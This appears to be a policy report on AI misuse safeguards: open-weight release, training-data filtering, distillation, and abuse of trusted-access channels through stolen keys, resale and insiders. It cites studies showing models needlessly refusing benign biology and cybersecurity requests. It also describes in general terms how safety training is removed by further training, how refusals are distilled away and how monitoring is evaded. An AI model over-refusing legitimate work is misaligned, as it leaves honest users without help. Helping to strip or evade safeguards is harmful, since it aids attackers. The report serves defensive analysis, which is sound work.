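The results are also an outdated guide to open models in general. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders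 and wasn't one that OpenAI had used, but general weaknesses like those that held gpt-oss back are a poor long-term safeguard.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. They then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms, which was about 8% of the main training set.

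The stricter filter removed every suspect document. A milder version used a classifier to let some harmless ones back in during the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On the harder of two tests of weapons-related biology, the filtered models did no better than chance.

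O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of weapons-related biology text, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Circuit breaking quickly wore off even when the extra training used ordinary Wikipedia articles.

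But ten thousand steps isn't much. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost $136 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could easily continue for longer. They think good data would be the bigger obstacle. The dataset they used and its tests had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

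The filtered models also did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer, so web search could undo some of the protection. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood extra training and supplied passages at the same time. Filtering seems to work for specialised knowledge but not for general tendencies, since models trained on data with less toxic text weren't consistently harder to corrupt.

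Partially filtering training data may achieve very little. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half, yet the model was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. A model trained on half of a large dataset can still learn most of what it would have learned from all of it.

Newer work suggests that developers can improve on filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal training on filtered data with steps that pushed the model away from medical text. With a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filtering removes more ability from larger models, but the largest model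 in that experiment had 1.8 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to TechInformed, which is more than 1,500 times as many.

Developers have also tried to make finished models resist modification, with disappointing results. According to *TamperBench* (2026), inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, but outside testers have found that even the best last only several hundred.

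In cybersecurity, it is harder to decide what to remove, because fixing flaws takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting them. Moonshot cut hacking data before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted to make the model worse at writing working exploits (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Mythos 5 at attacking three new simulated networks. An attacker can often get through a network with stolen passwords and known flaws, so a model that is worse at writing exploits may still be dangerous. Moonshot also can't take back the weights of Kimi K3, which it published before making these cuts.

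O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to use filtering in closed channels too. A developer could train one model without the hazardous knowledge and connect it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users. If the developer published the weights, it would not release the database with them.

### Staged release and withholding

A developer can offer a model through its own app and API before publishing the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 this way on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting exploits or other offensive operations. Moonshot still published the weights. It also left less than two weeks between launching K3.1 Pro and publishing that model's weights.

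A staged release gives outsiders time to find problems, but it works as a safeguard only if the developer is willing to delay the second stage. Eleven days is also far too short to retrain the model on filtered data, which is the most durable fix. A developer could commit in advance to stopping publication if tests produce certain results, and leave a few months to act on them.

Releasing weights only to approved researchers keeps some of the benefits of openness, but a single leaked copy would defeat the restriction. Withholding the weights altogether preserves the most control. Toh and Jain would withhold them for all frontier systems and keep small models for teaching as open as possible.

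### Whether only added risk counts

Toh and Jain think the least controllable channel needs the strictest release standard, partly because a developer's tests of the original model may not apply to the versions other people make from it. The opposing view is that a release does harm only if it gives attackers something they couldn't already get.

The threshold rule can be extended to cover this disagreement. Let *a* be the share of the expected harm that wouldn't have happened without the release. With *p*, *B* and *L* as before, the developer should publish only if

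(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *a* × *L*

Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is malicious, *B* is 1 and *L* is 1,000,000. If attackers have no alternative, *a* is 1, and the expected harm per request is 10 times the benefit. If other models would have enabled 95% of the harm anyway, *a* is 0.05 and the harm falls to half the benefit, so the developer should publish the weights.

That calculation discounts the harm but not the benefit, which is inconsistent. If a similar open model is already available to attackers, it is also available to honest users. If the benefit is also 95% lower, the harm is again 10 times the benefit, and the developer should withhold the weights. A developer who relies on added risk therefore needs to explain what honest users would gain that existing open models don't give them.

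Added risk can also build up across releases. If each new model makes attackers 5% more dangerous than the last one did, no single release looks alarming, but after 15 releases the danger has roughly doubled. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four important open-weight releases between February and August 2026. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and recommended that developers consider absolute risk as well. For weapons that could kill large numbers of people, an absolute limit makes more sense than a comparison with a competitor's recent release.

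Open weights have substantial benefits. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that organisations can run open models privately and adapt them, and the provider can't change or withdraw them later. Safety researchers need access to the weights for some of their work. Amazon (2026) gave customers' wish for control as a reason for publishing the weights of its Ergo model on December 1. Independent researchers who can't get into the higher tiers of trusted access can still use open models to look for flaws. In 2024, a US government report concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended preparing to act as models improved.

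An article in Just Security proposes a single set of tests for open and closed models, including one of how easily users can jailbreak them. Jailbreak resistance matters less for open weights, because someone who can retrain the model doesn't need a jailbreak. It would be fairer to test a closed model with its safeguards running and an open one after a serious attempt to remove them, since that is what an attacker would have to work with. The acceptable risk would be the same for both, but the open model would usually have to be less capable to pass.

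### How far behind open models are

Restrictions on closed models might seem pointless if open models are nearly as good. The usual way to measure the gap is to find the closed model that an open one matches and count the time between their releases. AISI has done this for cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI, while *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general ability.

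| Source and test | Open model | Closed model it matched | Gap at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Less than 7 months |
| AISI, newer simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier of the time | 6–7 months |
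| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| Raschka, general index | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days |

For most of 2025, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity. The gap has narrowed since then, although AISI thinks it has stayed about the same since July.

Well-known benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Amazon reported scores of 77.9 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 74.2 for Ergo, both ahead of the closed Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3. But on a private set of tasks from Amazon's businesses, Opus scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. On unfamiliar work, open models may trail closed ones by several months more than in Raschka's figures. Raschka also notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

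A few months can make a big difference to what attackers can do. When Kimi K3 came out, it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. In a test of exploit writing, the US models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. The evaluators had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards. In normal use, those safeguards were therefore limiting access to abilities that attackers couldn't yet get from a downloadable model.

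Restrictions on closed models still have some value, but in cybersecurity they seem to delay attackers by roughly four to seven months. Defenders benefit from that delay if they use the best models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. An organisation that takes a year to install a patch benefits much less.

Developers should also review old restrictions as open models improve. Once an open model can write a certain kind of exploit, refusing to write it in a closed channel prevents less harm, so *L* is smaller and the cut-off should rise. It should rise only partway, because some people who misuse a chat app wouldn't bother to find and run an open model.

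### Who can run open models, and who does

A very large model is difficult to run at home. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up half a byte, the weights alone need 1.4 terabytes of memory, which takes at least ten data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes each. A criminal group could rent that many chips, though a bored teenager probably wouldn't.

Most users can instead pay a company that already hosts the model. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt at its simulated network attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But a hosting company can keep logs and ban accounts, so attackers who use one give up some of the privacy that makes open weights attractive.

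The skill needed to run an AI-led attack is also falling. Anthropic notes that free software such as PentAGI now provides much of the tooling. Model refusals add little difficulty. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or sensitive biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of AISI's tasks, the testers simply tried again a few times.

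Serious offenders have used closed models even though open models were available. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage operator who used Claude to rebuild malware whenever security software detected it. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. These offenders risked being caught or stole access, which suggests that they thought the closed models were better.

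Anthropic can't see attackers who use only open models, though, so its cases don't show what share of offenders prefer Claude. Some of the cases also date from before GLM-5.2 came out in June, and an attacker choosing a model today would have much better open options.

### Harms that don't need a frontier model

For some kinds of abuse, the capability gap hardly matters. People have been able to download realistic image generators since 2022, and anyone who kept a copy can still use it to make sexual images of a real person without consent. A stricter standard for new models might stop the images from becoming more convincing or easier to produce, but it can't remove the old generators. Action against the sites that distribute such models, the apps built on them and the people who share the images would probably prevent more of this abuse.

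Simple fraud is similar, since scammers don't depend on the best models. Withholding a new model to prevent romance scams would mainly deprive honest users of it.

For long network attacks, by contrast, a delay of several months can prevent real damage, because open models have only recently become able to carry them out and each improvement lets attackers take on better-defended targets. The case for filtering and withholding is strongest for biological weapons. The necessary knowledge is specialised enough for filtering to work, the harm could be enormous, and AISI's cybersecurity results don't show how close open models are to giving serious help with such weapons.

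### How distillation strips out safeguards

A closed model's abilities can also end up in an open one through distillation. A company that trains a model on a closed model's answers without permission can leave out the refusals. The new model may then learn some of the original's skill without learning when to refuse. The original developer's classifiers, account bans and identity checks don't carry over, because they were never part of the model.

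Zhipu, the company that tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities, now calls itself Z.ai and publishes the open-weight GLM series. GLM-5.3 came out in August, but the timing doesn't show that Zhipu trained it on Claude's answers.

Safeguards in closed channels can limit what another model learns through distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was far behind at writing exploits. This would make sense if Moonshot had trained it on outputs from the public versions of closed models, which refuse many such requests or pass them to a weaker model. But Moonshot may instead have trained Kimi K3 less on this kind of work.

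Distillation is another reason for developers to be careful about loosening safeguards for approved customers. Suppose a customer secretly collects 50,000 working exploits from the developer's model and uses them to train an open model. The developer can ban the customer, but anyone who downloads the open model can still benefit from those answers. When a developer estimates *L* for a channel with fewer refusals, it should include the harm from models trained this way as well as any harm the customer might do directly.

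## How malicious users get into trusted channels

A trusted channel with lighter safeguards gives attackers a reason to pose as trusted customers. An attacker can steal an approved customer's credentials, apply under false pretences or buy access from a customer who resells it. An approved person can also misuse their own access. Screening applicants mainly catches false applications, so the lighter safeguards are only safe if other measures address stolen credentials, resale and misuse by approved users.

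Most of the 2026 evidence concerns ordinary business and API accounts. But Anthropic has also seen groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes.

### Stolen credentials

An API key works for whoever holds it. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters stole a key from a company's software suppliers and used it for about three weeks, breaking into a French retail chain and probing an identity service. In a separate case in spring 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, which included European political parties, media organisations and their software suppliers.

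A thief can use a stolen key to get free computing, sell it, or pass as its owner. Passing as the owner may be the most valuable use in a channel with lighter checks, because the thief inherits the owner's good record and any reduced safeguards.

A criminal trying to reach an unreleased Claude model started by stealing an AI vendor's keys, which gave access to several companies' models, and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The criminal never reached the unreleased model, but the attempt shows why a developer has to care about the security of its suppliers and testers as well as its own.

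In all three cases, the thieves took the keys from customers' systems, not from Anthropic's. The customers were honest, so a stricter identity check on them would not have helped.

One stolen key can also considerably raise a channel's base rate of malicious requests. Suppose 1,000 verified security firms each send 10,000 requests a month, all legitimate. A thief then uses one firm's stolen key to send another 50,000 that month. About 1 request in 200 is now malicious, although every customer is who they claimed to be. The firm's traffic has risen sixfold, which should prompt an investigation however good its credentials are. A more patient thief who sent fewer requests would be harder to notice.

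The theft of $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 began with an attack on trusted employees. Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* that the hackers approached a software engineer with a fake job offer. During the second interview, in September, they persuaded the engineer to download an assignment containing malicious code. They then took over two more devices, reached critical wallet tools by October 29, and used stolen employee credentials to start the transfers. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied involvement.

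*Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Binance listed compromised internal AI tools among the hackers' techniques, and that the tools helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets. This shows that an AI tool inside a company can be useful to an intruder because colleagues and other systems already trust it. The theft isn't evidence that anyone got past an AI company's customer checks. The intrusion succeeded even though Binance had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts that year.

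### False applications

Identity checks can fail even when the documents are real. The criminal who attacked the AI vendors also used a fake website to take victims through a genuine identity check, then took over the verified session. Another part of the operation created accounts automatically and got them through identity checks at exchanges and marketplaces. Those businesses weren't AI companies, but an AI company's check could have the same weakness if it relies on the same kind of documents.

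Evidence of skill can mislead a developer too. One of the ShinyHunters-linked attackers claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the attacker had also broken into and extorted. Anthropic traced a separate espionage operation to a Chinese-speaking group that included two computer science undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. People like these could have a real record of security work, but a bounty payment shows that someone can find flaws, which good attackers can also do.

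Applicants can also try more than once. Anthropic lets people it has turned down for the Cyber Verification Program reapply after seven days, which is fair to honest applicants who forgot a document. If each attempt by an impostor had an independent 5% chance of success, an impostor who applied ten times would have about a 40% chance of being approved at least once. A developer can make it much harder to get in this way by linking new applications to earlier rejections, even when the applicant uses a new name.

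### Resale and zero data retention

A reseller can pass every check on its own identity and then let in people the developer would have rejected. Anthropic says the Chinese AI company MiniMax set up a shell company that sold access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic believes MiniMax did this to collect users' conversations and train on them. The shell company didn't disclose its connection to MiniMax, so customers could have bought access in good faith without knowing who was reading their conversations.

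Some resellers also cheat their customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap Claude access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group also used its software to steal the customers' Anthropic credentials, which it then sold to other resellers.

Zero data retention makes resale harder to investigate. The chikungunya grant application that Anthropic's classifier blocked in May 2026 led the company to a platform serving dozens of life scientists. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention to hide the content.

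Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator was back within days and the scientists kept using Claude through partners with zero data retention. Anthropic doesn't accuse the scientists of intending harm, but it lists abuse of zero data retention among the ways "state actors of concern" evade its controls.

Checking requests as they arrived worked for the original application, because the classifier blocked every exchange connected with it. Claude later helped edit material from the same research, which now described the changes to the virus as removing functions instead of adding them. An editor who saw only that text might have no reason to object. Connecting it with the earlier application requires stored records, or at least a system that can recognise related requests.

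Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards adds automated monitoring to zero data retention. But it would have sent any flags to the customer's own staff, who might have worked for the platform's operator.

### Approved insiders

The best-known case from a restricted programme is the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One of them worked for a contractor that did evaluations for Anthropic, and the group used that person's credentials, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

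The group reportedly used Mythos regularly, but not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems. Even if the group did no damage, it had access to a model that Anthropic was trying to restrict to a small number of companies.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, as saying that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. A leak can be likely even when each person is unlikely to share access. If each approved person has a 1 in 5,000 chance of sharing access in a given year, a programme with 5,000 people has a 63% chance of at least one leak that year. A team of 75, the limit per organisation for Anthropic's Red Team Access,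 has a 1.5% chance, but 100 full teams would have a 78% chance between them.

An insider can cause harm without sharing anything. A tester at a bank could use the bank's approved access to write an exploit for a target of their own choosing. The bank has been honest with the AI developer, the tester has passed a background check, and the request may look like ordinary work. The bank is better placed than the developer to notice the misuse, because it knows which systems it asked the tester to examine.

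### What each control can stop

The conditions for trusted access address different routes, and each leaves some gaps:

| Control | What it limits | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived keys | How long a stolen key works | Fast attacks, and malware that collects each new key |
| Phishing-resistant login | Theft of login details through fake websites | Sessions stolen from an infected device |
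| Named seats | How many people can leak or misuse access | An approved person acting alone |
| Address allowlist | Use of a stolen key from an unapproved network | An intruder already inside the customer's network |
| Ban on resale | Open sharing with outside customers | Resellers who hide what they are doing |
| Retained logs | Misuse spread over many requests | Damage done before anyone reviews the logs |

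If the key that criminals used for three weeks had expired after seven days, they would have lost access for at least two thirds of that time. A key stolen at a random point in its week would have worked for three and a half days on average. But a seven-day limit is too slow to stop an attack like another by the same group, which went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

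Anthropic is moving away from stored keys altogether. It already requires API customers to turn them off for Red Team and Specialized Access. It recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a customer's software proves its identity to get a temporary credential. This leaves less for a thief to find in old code, but it doesn't help much if the thief controls the machine that requests the credentials.

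Address allowlists work well alongside short-lived keys, because a thief who copies a key usually wants to use it from another address. OpenAI requires an allowlist for GPT-6 Cyber. It also requires Private Safety Processing for customers who use that model with zero data retention, to avoid combining the loosest refusals with the least monitoring.

Bans on resale depend on the developer noticing violations. An account resold to a dozen unrelated customers may have an odd mixture of subjects, languages and working hours, and an automated system can look for this pattern without anyone reading every conversation. If the developer finds resale, the ban gives it clear grounds to remove the account, even if none of the hidden users did anything malicious.

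### Trial runs at the airport

Airport security has the same problem with people who learn which checks apply to them. In 1999, US airports began using CAPS, a system that scored passengers against a secret profile and selected the highest scorers for extra attention. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued in *Carnival Booth* that terrorists could defeat CAPS without learning what was in the profile.

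A group sends its members on ordinary flights with nothing illegal in their bags. Anyone selected for extra screening will notice, because staff search their bags or send them to a separate line. The group repeats these flights until it finds a member who is consistently not selected, then sends that person to carry out the attack.

Suppose an airport has enough staff to search 8% of passengers thoroughly. If it chooses them all at random, every attacker has an 8% chance of being searched. If it uses a profile to pick 6% and chooses the other 2% at random, an attacker who knows that the profile ignores them has only a 2% chance. The profile makes the airport safer against attackers who match it, but a group that tests it can find members it ignores and send them instead.

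Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that a trial run can also deter an attacker. In their example, basic screening stops 20% of attackers and thorough screening stops 85%. The profile selects a lone attacker for thorough screening with 60% probability, and there are no random searches. The attacker proceeds only if the chance of success is at least 25%.

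Without a trial run, the attacker expects to succeed 41% of the time and goes ahead. With a trial run, there is a 60% chance that the attacker learns the screening is thorough and gives up. Otherwise the attacker goes ahead with an 80% chance of success, so the overall chance of a successful attack falls to 32%.

The chance of a successful attack depends on how many people the attackers can send. If they have two members whose chances of selection are independent, the probability that at least one avoids selection is 64%, and the chance of a successful attack rises to about 51%. Martonosi and Barnett doubted that terrorist groups have an unlimited supply of unconnected members. But AI systems are much easier to test than airports, so the need for trial runs is probably less of a deterrent.

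Their model also explains why the basic check matters so much. If basic screening stops a share d_1 of attackers, thorough screening stops d_2, and the profile selects an attacker with probability *k*, the chance of stopping an attack is

d_1 + *k* × (d_2 − d_1)

The figures above give 59%. Making the profile 10 percentage points better at selecting attackers raises it to 65.5%. Making the basic and thorough screening each 10 points better raises it to 69%. Everyone goes through the basic screening, including attackers the profile misses. In a trusted channel, the equivalent of basic screening is whatever safeguards still apply to a user after approval.

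### Why searching in proportion to risk wastes effort

Even a perfectly accurate profile can lead screeners to search the same people too often. William Press showed in 2009 that when screening keeps no record of past searches, an innocent traveller with a high risk score is searched again and again. *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling* (Schneier, 2010) quotes his finding that searching people in proportion to their risk is no more efficient than choosing them at random.

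Let u_i be the probability that person i is the attacker, and s_i the share of searches that fall on that person. Assume that one person is the attacker and that a search always finds the weapon. On average, it takes 1/s_i searches to reach person i, so the expected number needed to find the attacker is

Σ u_i / s_i

If the searches are proportional to risk, s_i equals u_i and every term is 1, so the sum is the number of people in the population, the same as with random searches. The airport can do better by moving searches towards the people for whom a small increase in s_i reduces the sum most. This reduction is proportional to u_i / s_i², so it is equal for everyone when s_i is proportional to the square root of u_i. Scientific American's *Face Value* explains that a person nine times as likely as the average traveller to be a terrorist would therefore be searched three times as often.

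Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 are each nine times as likely to be the attacker as each of the other 900.

| How the airport chooses | Share of searches on the 100 | Expected searches to find the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 1,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 50% | 1,000 |
| By the square root of risk | 25% | 800 |

The square-root rule saves a fifth of the searches. It would save less if the risk estimates were wrong, and it doesn't allow for attackers who make trial runs.

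Automated AI monitoring avoids the trade-off in the 8% example because it can check every request, but human reviewers still face it because they can examine only a small share of accounts.

A developer can also keep a list of the accounts it has reviewed. If the airport in the table never searched anyone twice and started with the 100 high-risk people, it would need only about 300 searches on average. An AI developer with good records should likewise start with its most suspicious accounts. But the list goes out of date, because a thief can take over an account the day after a reviewer clears it.

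Another advantage of log review over an airport search is that the user doesn't know it is happening. An attacker can learn which requests the model refuses by sending them, but can't easily tell whether anyone is examining the account. A developer can therefore reduce visible interruptions for approved users without revealing to attackers how much hidden monitoring remains.

### Which checks to loosen

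A developer can relax a check when verification has already dealt with the same risk. If the developer has confirmed that a firm professionally tests its own systems, it has good reason to let that firm's testers ask for exploits. It could raise the refusal threshold for that work, and only in the project where they do it. The firm's biology requests should get the usual treatment, because a penetration-testing certificate is no evidence about them.

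Checks for stolen keys, unusual locations and hidden resale should still apply to approved users, because verification doesn't cover what happens to an account afterwards. These checks may need to be stricter, since approved accounts are worth more to a thief. The minimum safeguards that all channels share against the most severe harms should apply to approved users too, so that they also restrict anyone who takes over an approved account.

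Human review is the best candidate for random selection. Suppose a developer has 10,000 verified accounts and can review 400 a month. It could examine the 100 most suspicious and choose the other 300 at random. An account that raised no suspicion would have about a 3% chance of review each month, or 31% over a year.

Occasional random reviews are enough to keep anyone from being sure they will avoid scrutiny, but they would rarely catch a stolen key in time. If a thief used a key for three weeks, the chance of a random review in that time would be only about 2%, so automated checks would have to find most short-lived abuse.

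Where customers keep their own logs, an outside auditor should pick the sample, because a reseller could choose only harmless conversations.

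## What safeguards cost honest users

In the threshold rule, *B* is the loss from refusing an honest user. Developers have published figures on how often their safeguards interrupt people, but very little on how much people lose when that happens. The frequency figures can also be misleading, because the interruptions mostly affect a few kinds of work.

### What a share of sessions hides

Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions when it launched in June 2026, and the share with a false positive was presumably lower because some of those sessions involved real misuse. But suppose biologists and security workers account for 20 of every 1,000 sessions, and the safeguards trigger in all 20 and in another 20 of the remaining 980. The overall rate would be 4%, even though the specialists couldn't use the model for their work at all.

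Independent testers found that the safeguards affected some kinds of tasks much more than others. According to the newsletter article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks in its general index and about 35% of those in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

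The rate of blocked sessions can also fall even if the safeguards haven't improved. If biologists give up on Fable and use something else, their blocked sessions disappear from the figures.

Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. According to AIChief's summary of tests by The Verge, Fable didn't answer questions about what causes hay fever or how asthma medicine works, although Opus 4.8 usually gave a correct answer in its place. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

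The August update described in that announcement cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. For the update, the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, described harmless uses in detail with advice from outside experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Most of the benefit went to people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

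The effect on total fallbacks varied greatly between channels. The second column below gives Anthropic's figures, as quoted in IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). If biology fallbacks fell by 85% in every channel and other fallbacks didn't change, we can calculate from these figures what share of fallbacks had been about biology.

| Channel | Fall in all fallbacks | Implied share about biology before the update |
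|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% |
| Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks | 55% | 65% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% |
| Claude Platform (the API) | 7% | 8% |

The same classifiers therefore burdened each channel differently. Consumers mostly triggered the biology rules, while programmers mostly triggered others, probably the cybersecurity rules. This gives some support to setting safeguards by channel, since a single setting can produce very different numbers of false positives across channels. But better definitions helped every channel, and Anthropic didn't need separate thresholds for that.

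Version 5.1 brought a similar change for cybersecurity in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes it both as 60% fewer false positives and as about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session. These measurements differ because an intervention can be correct. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allowed Fable to look for software flaws. Requests for penetration testing and exploit writing still went to Opus, so a professional tester may have noticed little difference.

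### Tests of needless refusals

Company figures can't show whether a model refuses harmless requests more often than its competitors do. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design requests, five times each. The requests came in groups of three that asked for the same kind of work on different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and one from a tightly regulated organism or a toxin. These are the refusal rates for the first and last kinds:

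| Model | Harmless target | Most dangerous target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 |

On this test, Opus 4.7 refused harmless requests more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, and both refused all of the most dangerous requests. The stricter version was therefore worse on this test, though it might have been better at resisting jailbreaks, which the test didn't include.

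Weidener and colleagues rank models by the difference in the last column, which puts Grok first. This ranking treats a point of needless refusal and a point of missed danger as equally bad. Suppose instead that 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, that malicious requests resemble the most dangerous kind, and that honest ones resemble the harmless kind. Under the threshold rule, Grok is the better choice if helping an attacker is less than about 1,650 times as bad as refusing an honest user, and Opus 4.6 is better above that ratio. For biological weapons, the ratio is probably well above 1,650.

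The Claude refusals probably came mostly from a filter, because 99.8% of them gave the same kind of reason. Refusal rates also varied widely by task. For harmless proteins, the four Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict a structure and 100% of requests to make a protein more stable.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 legitimate cybersecurity prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Models refused or gave watered-down answers to 12.2% of the prompts. The rate was 43.8% for requests to harden a system against attack and zero for requests to read logs.

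Saying that the work was authorised made refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned being on the defending team or made a similar claim, and 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed these claims from the prompts, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suspect that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. A stated purpose is weak evidence, but honest users shouldn't lose help by explaining themselves. A developer can avoid this problem by checking authorisation outside the conversation and passing the result to the model.

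The three models in that study date from 2024, so its percentages are weak evidence about current models. The sample also included no attackers, so the study can't show whether the refusals prevented enough misuse to justify the harm to honest users.

### People the safeguards blocked

Security researchers complained about Fable within a day of its launch. Matt Suiche told TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that asking for secure code was enough to be given the weaker model. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force team couldn't get Fable to read a blog post, according to InternetUA's *Блокує безпечні промпти. Кіберфахівці оцінили роботу ШІ-моделі Fable від Anthropic* (2026). Suiche still thought it sensible for a company to start with strict rules and loosen them later.

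Suiche's first complaint raises a security concern. If programmers get a weaker model whenever they ask for secure code, some will stop mentioning security, and the safeguard may leave more flaws for attackers to find.

Helton, who got into Anthropic's verification programme within days, had first been blocked when asking about new settings in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. A customer of the coding tool Cursor had a harder time. The customer, who was building security software, wrote in *Cyber blocks*, a post on Cursor's forum, that most prompts to Opus 4.8 triggered a block. Anthropic told the customer to apply through Cursor, but Cursor had no application process. Cursor replied that it was working on one and would offer it to Enterprise teams first.

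An honest user who is refused in a third-party product may have nobody to appeal to, because the product's maker doesn't control the classifier.

Bans can affect even more people at once. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* (alpinisme), an employee of an agricultural technology company describes how about 70 colleagues lost their Claude accounts on the same morning. A day and a half later, Anthropic had not responded to the appeal form. The company's API account kept working and Anthropic billed the company for its renewal, but administrators couldn't see the usage because Anthropic had banned their email addresses.

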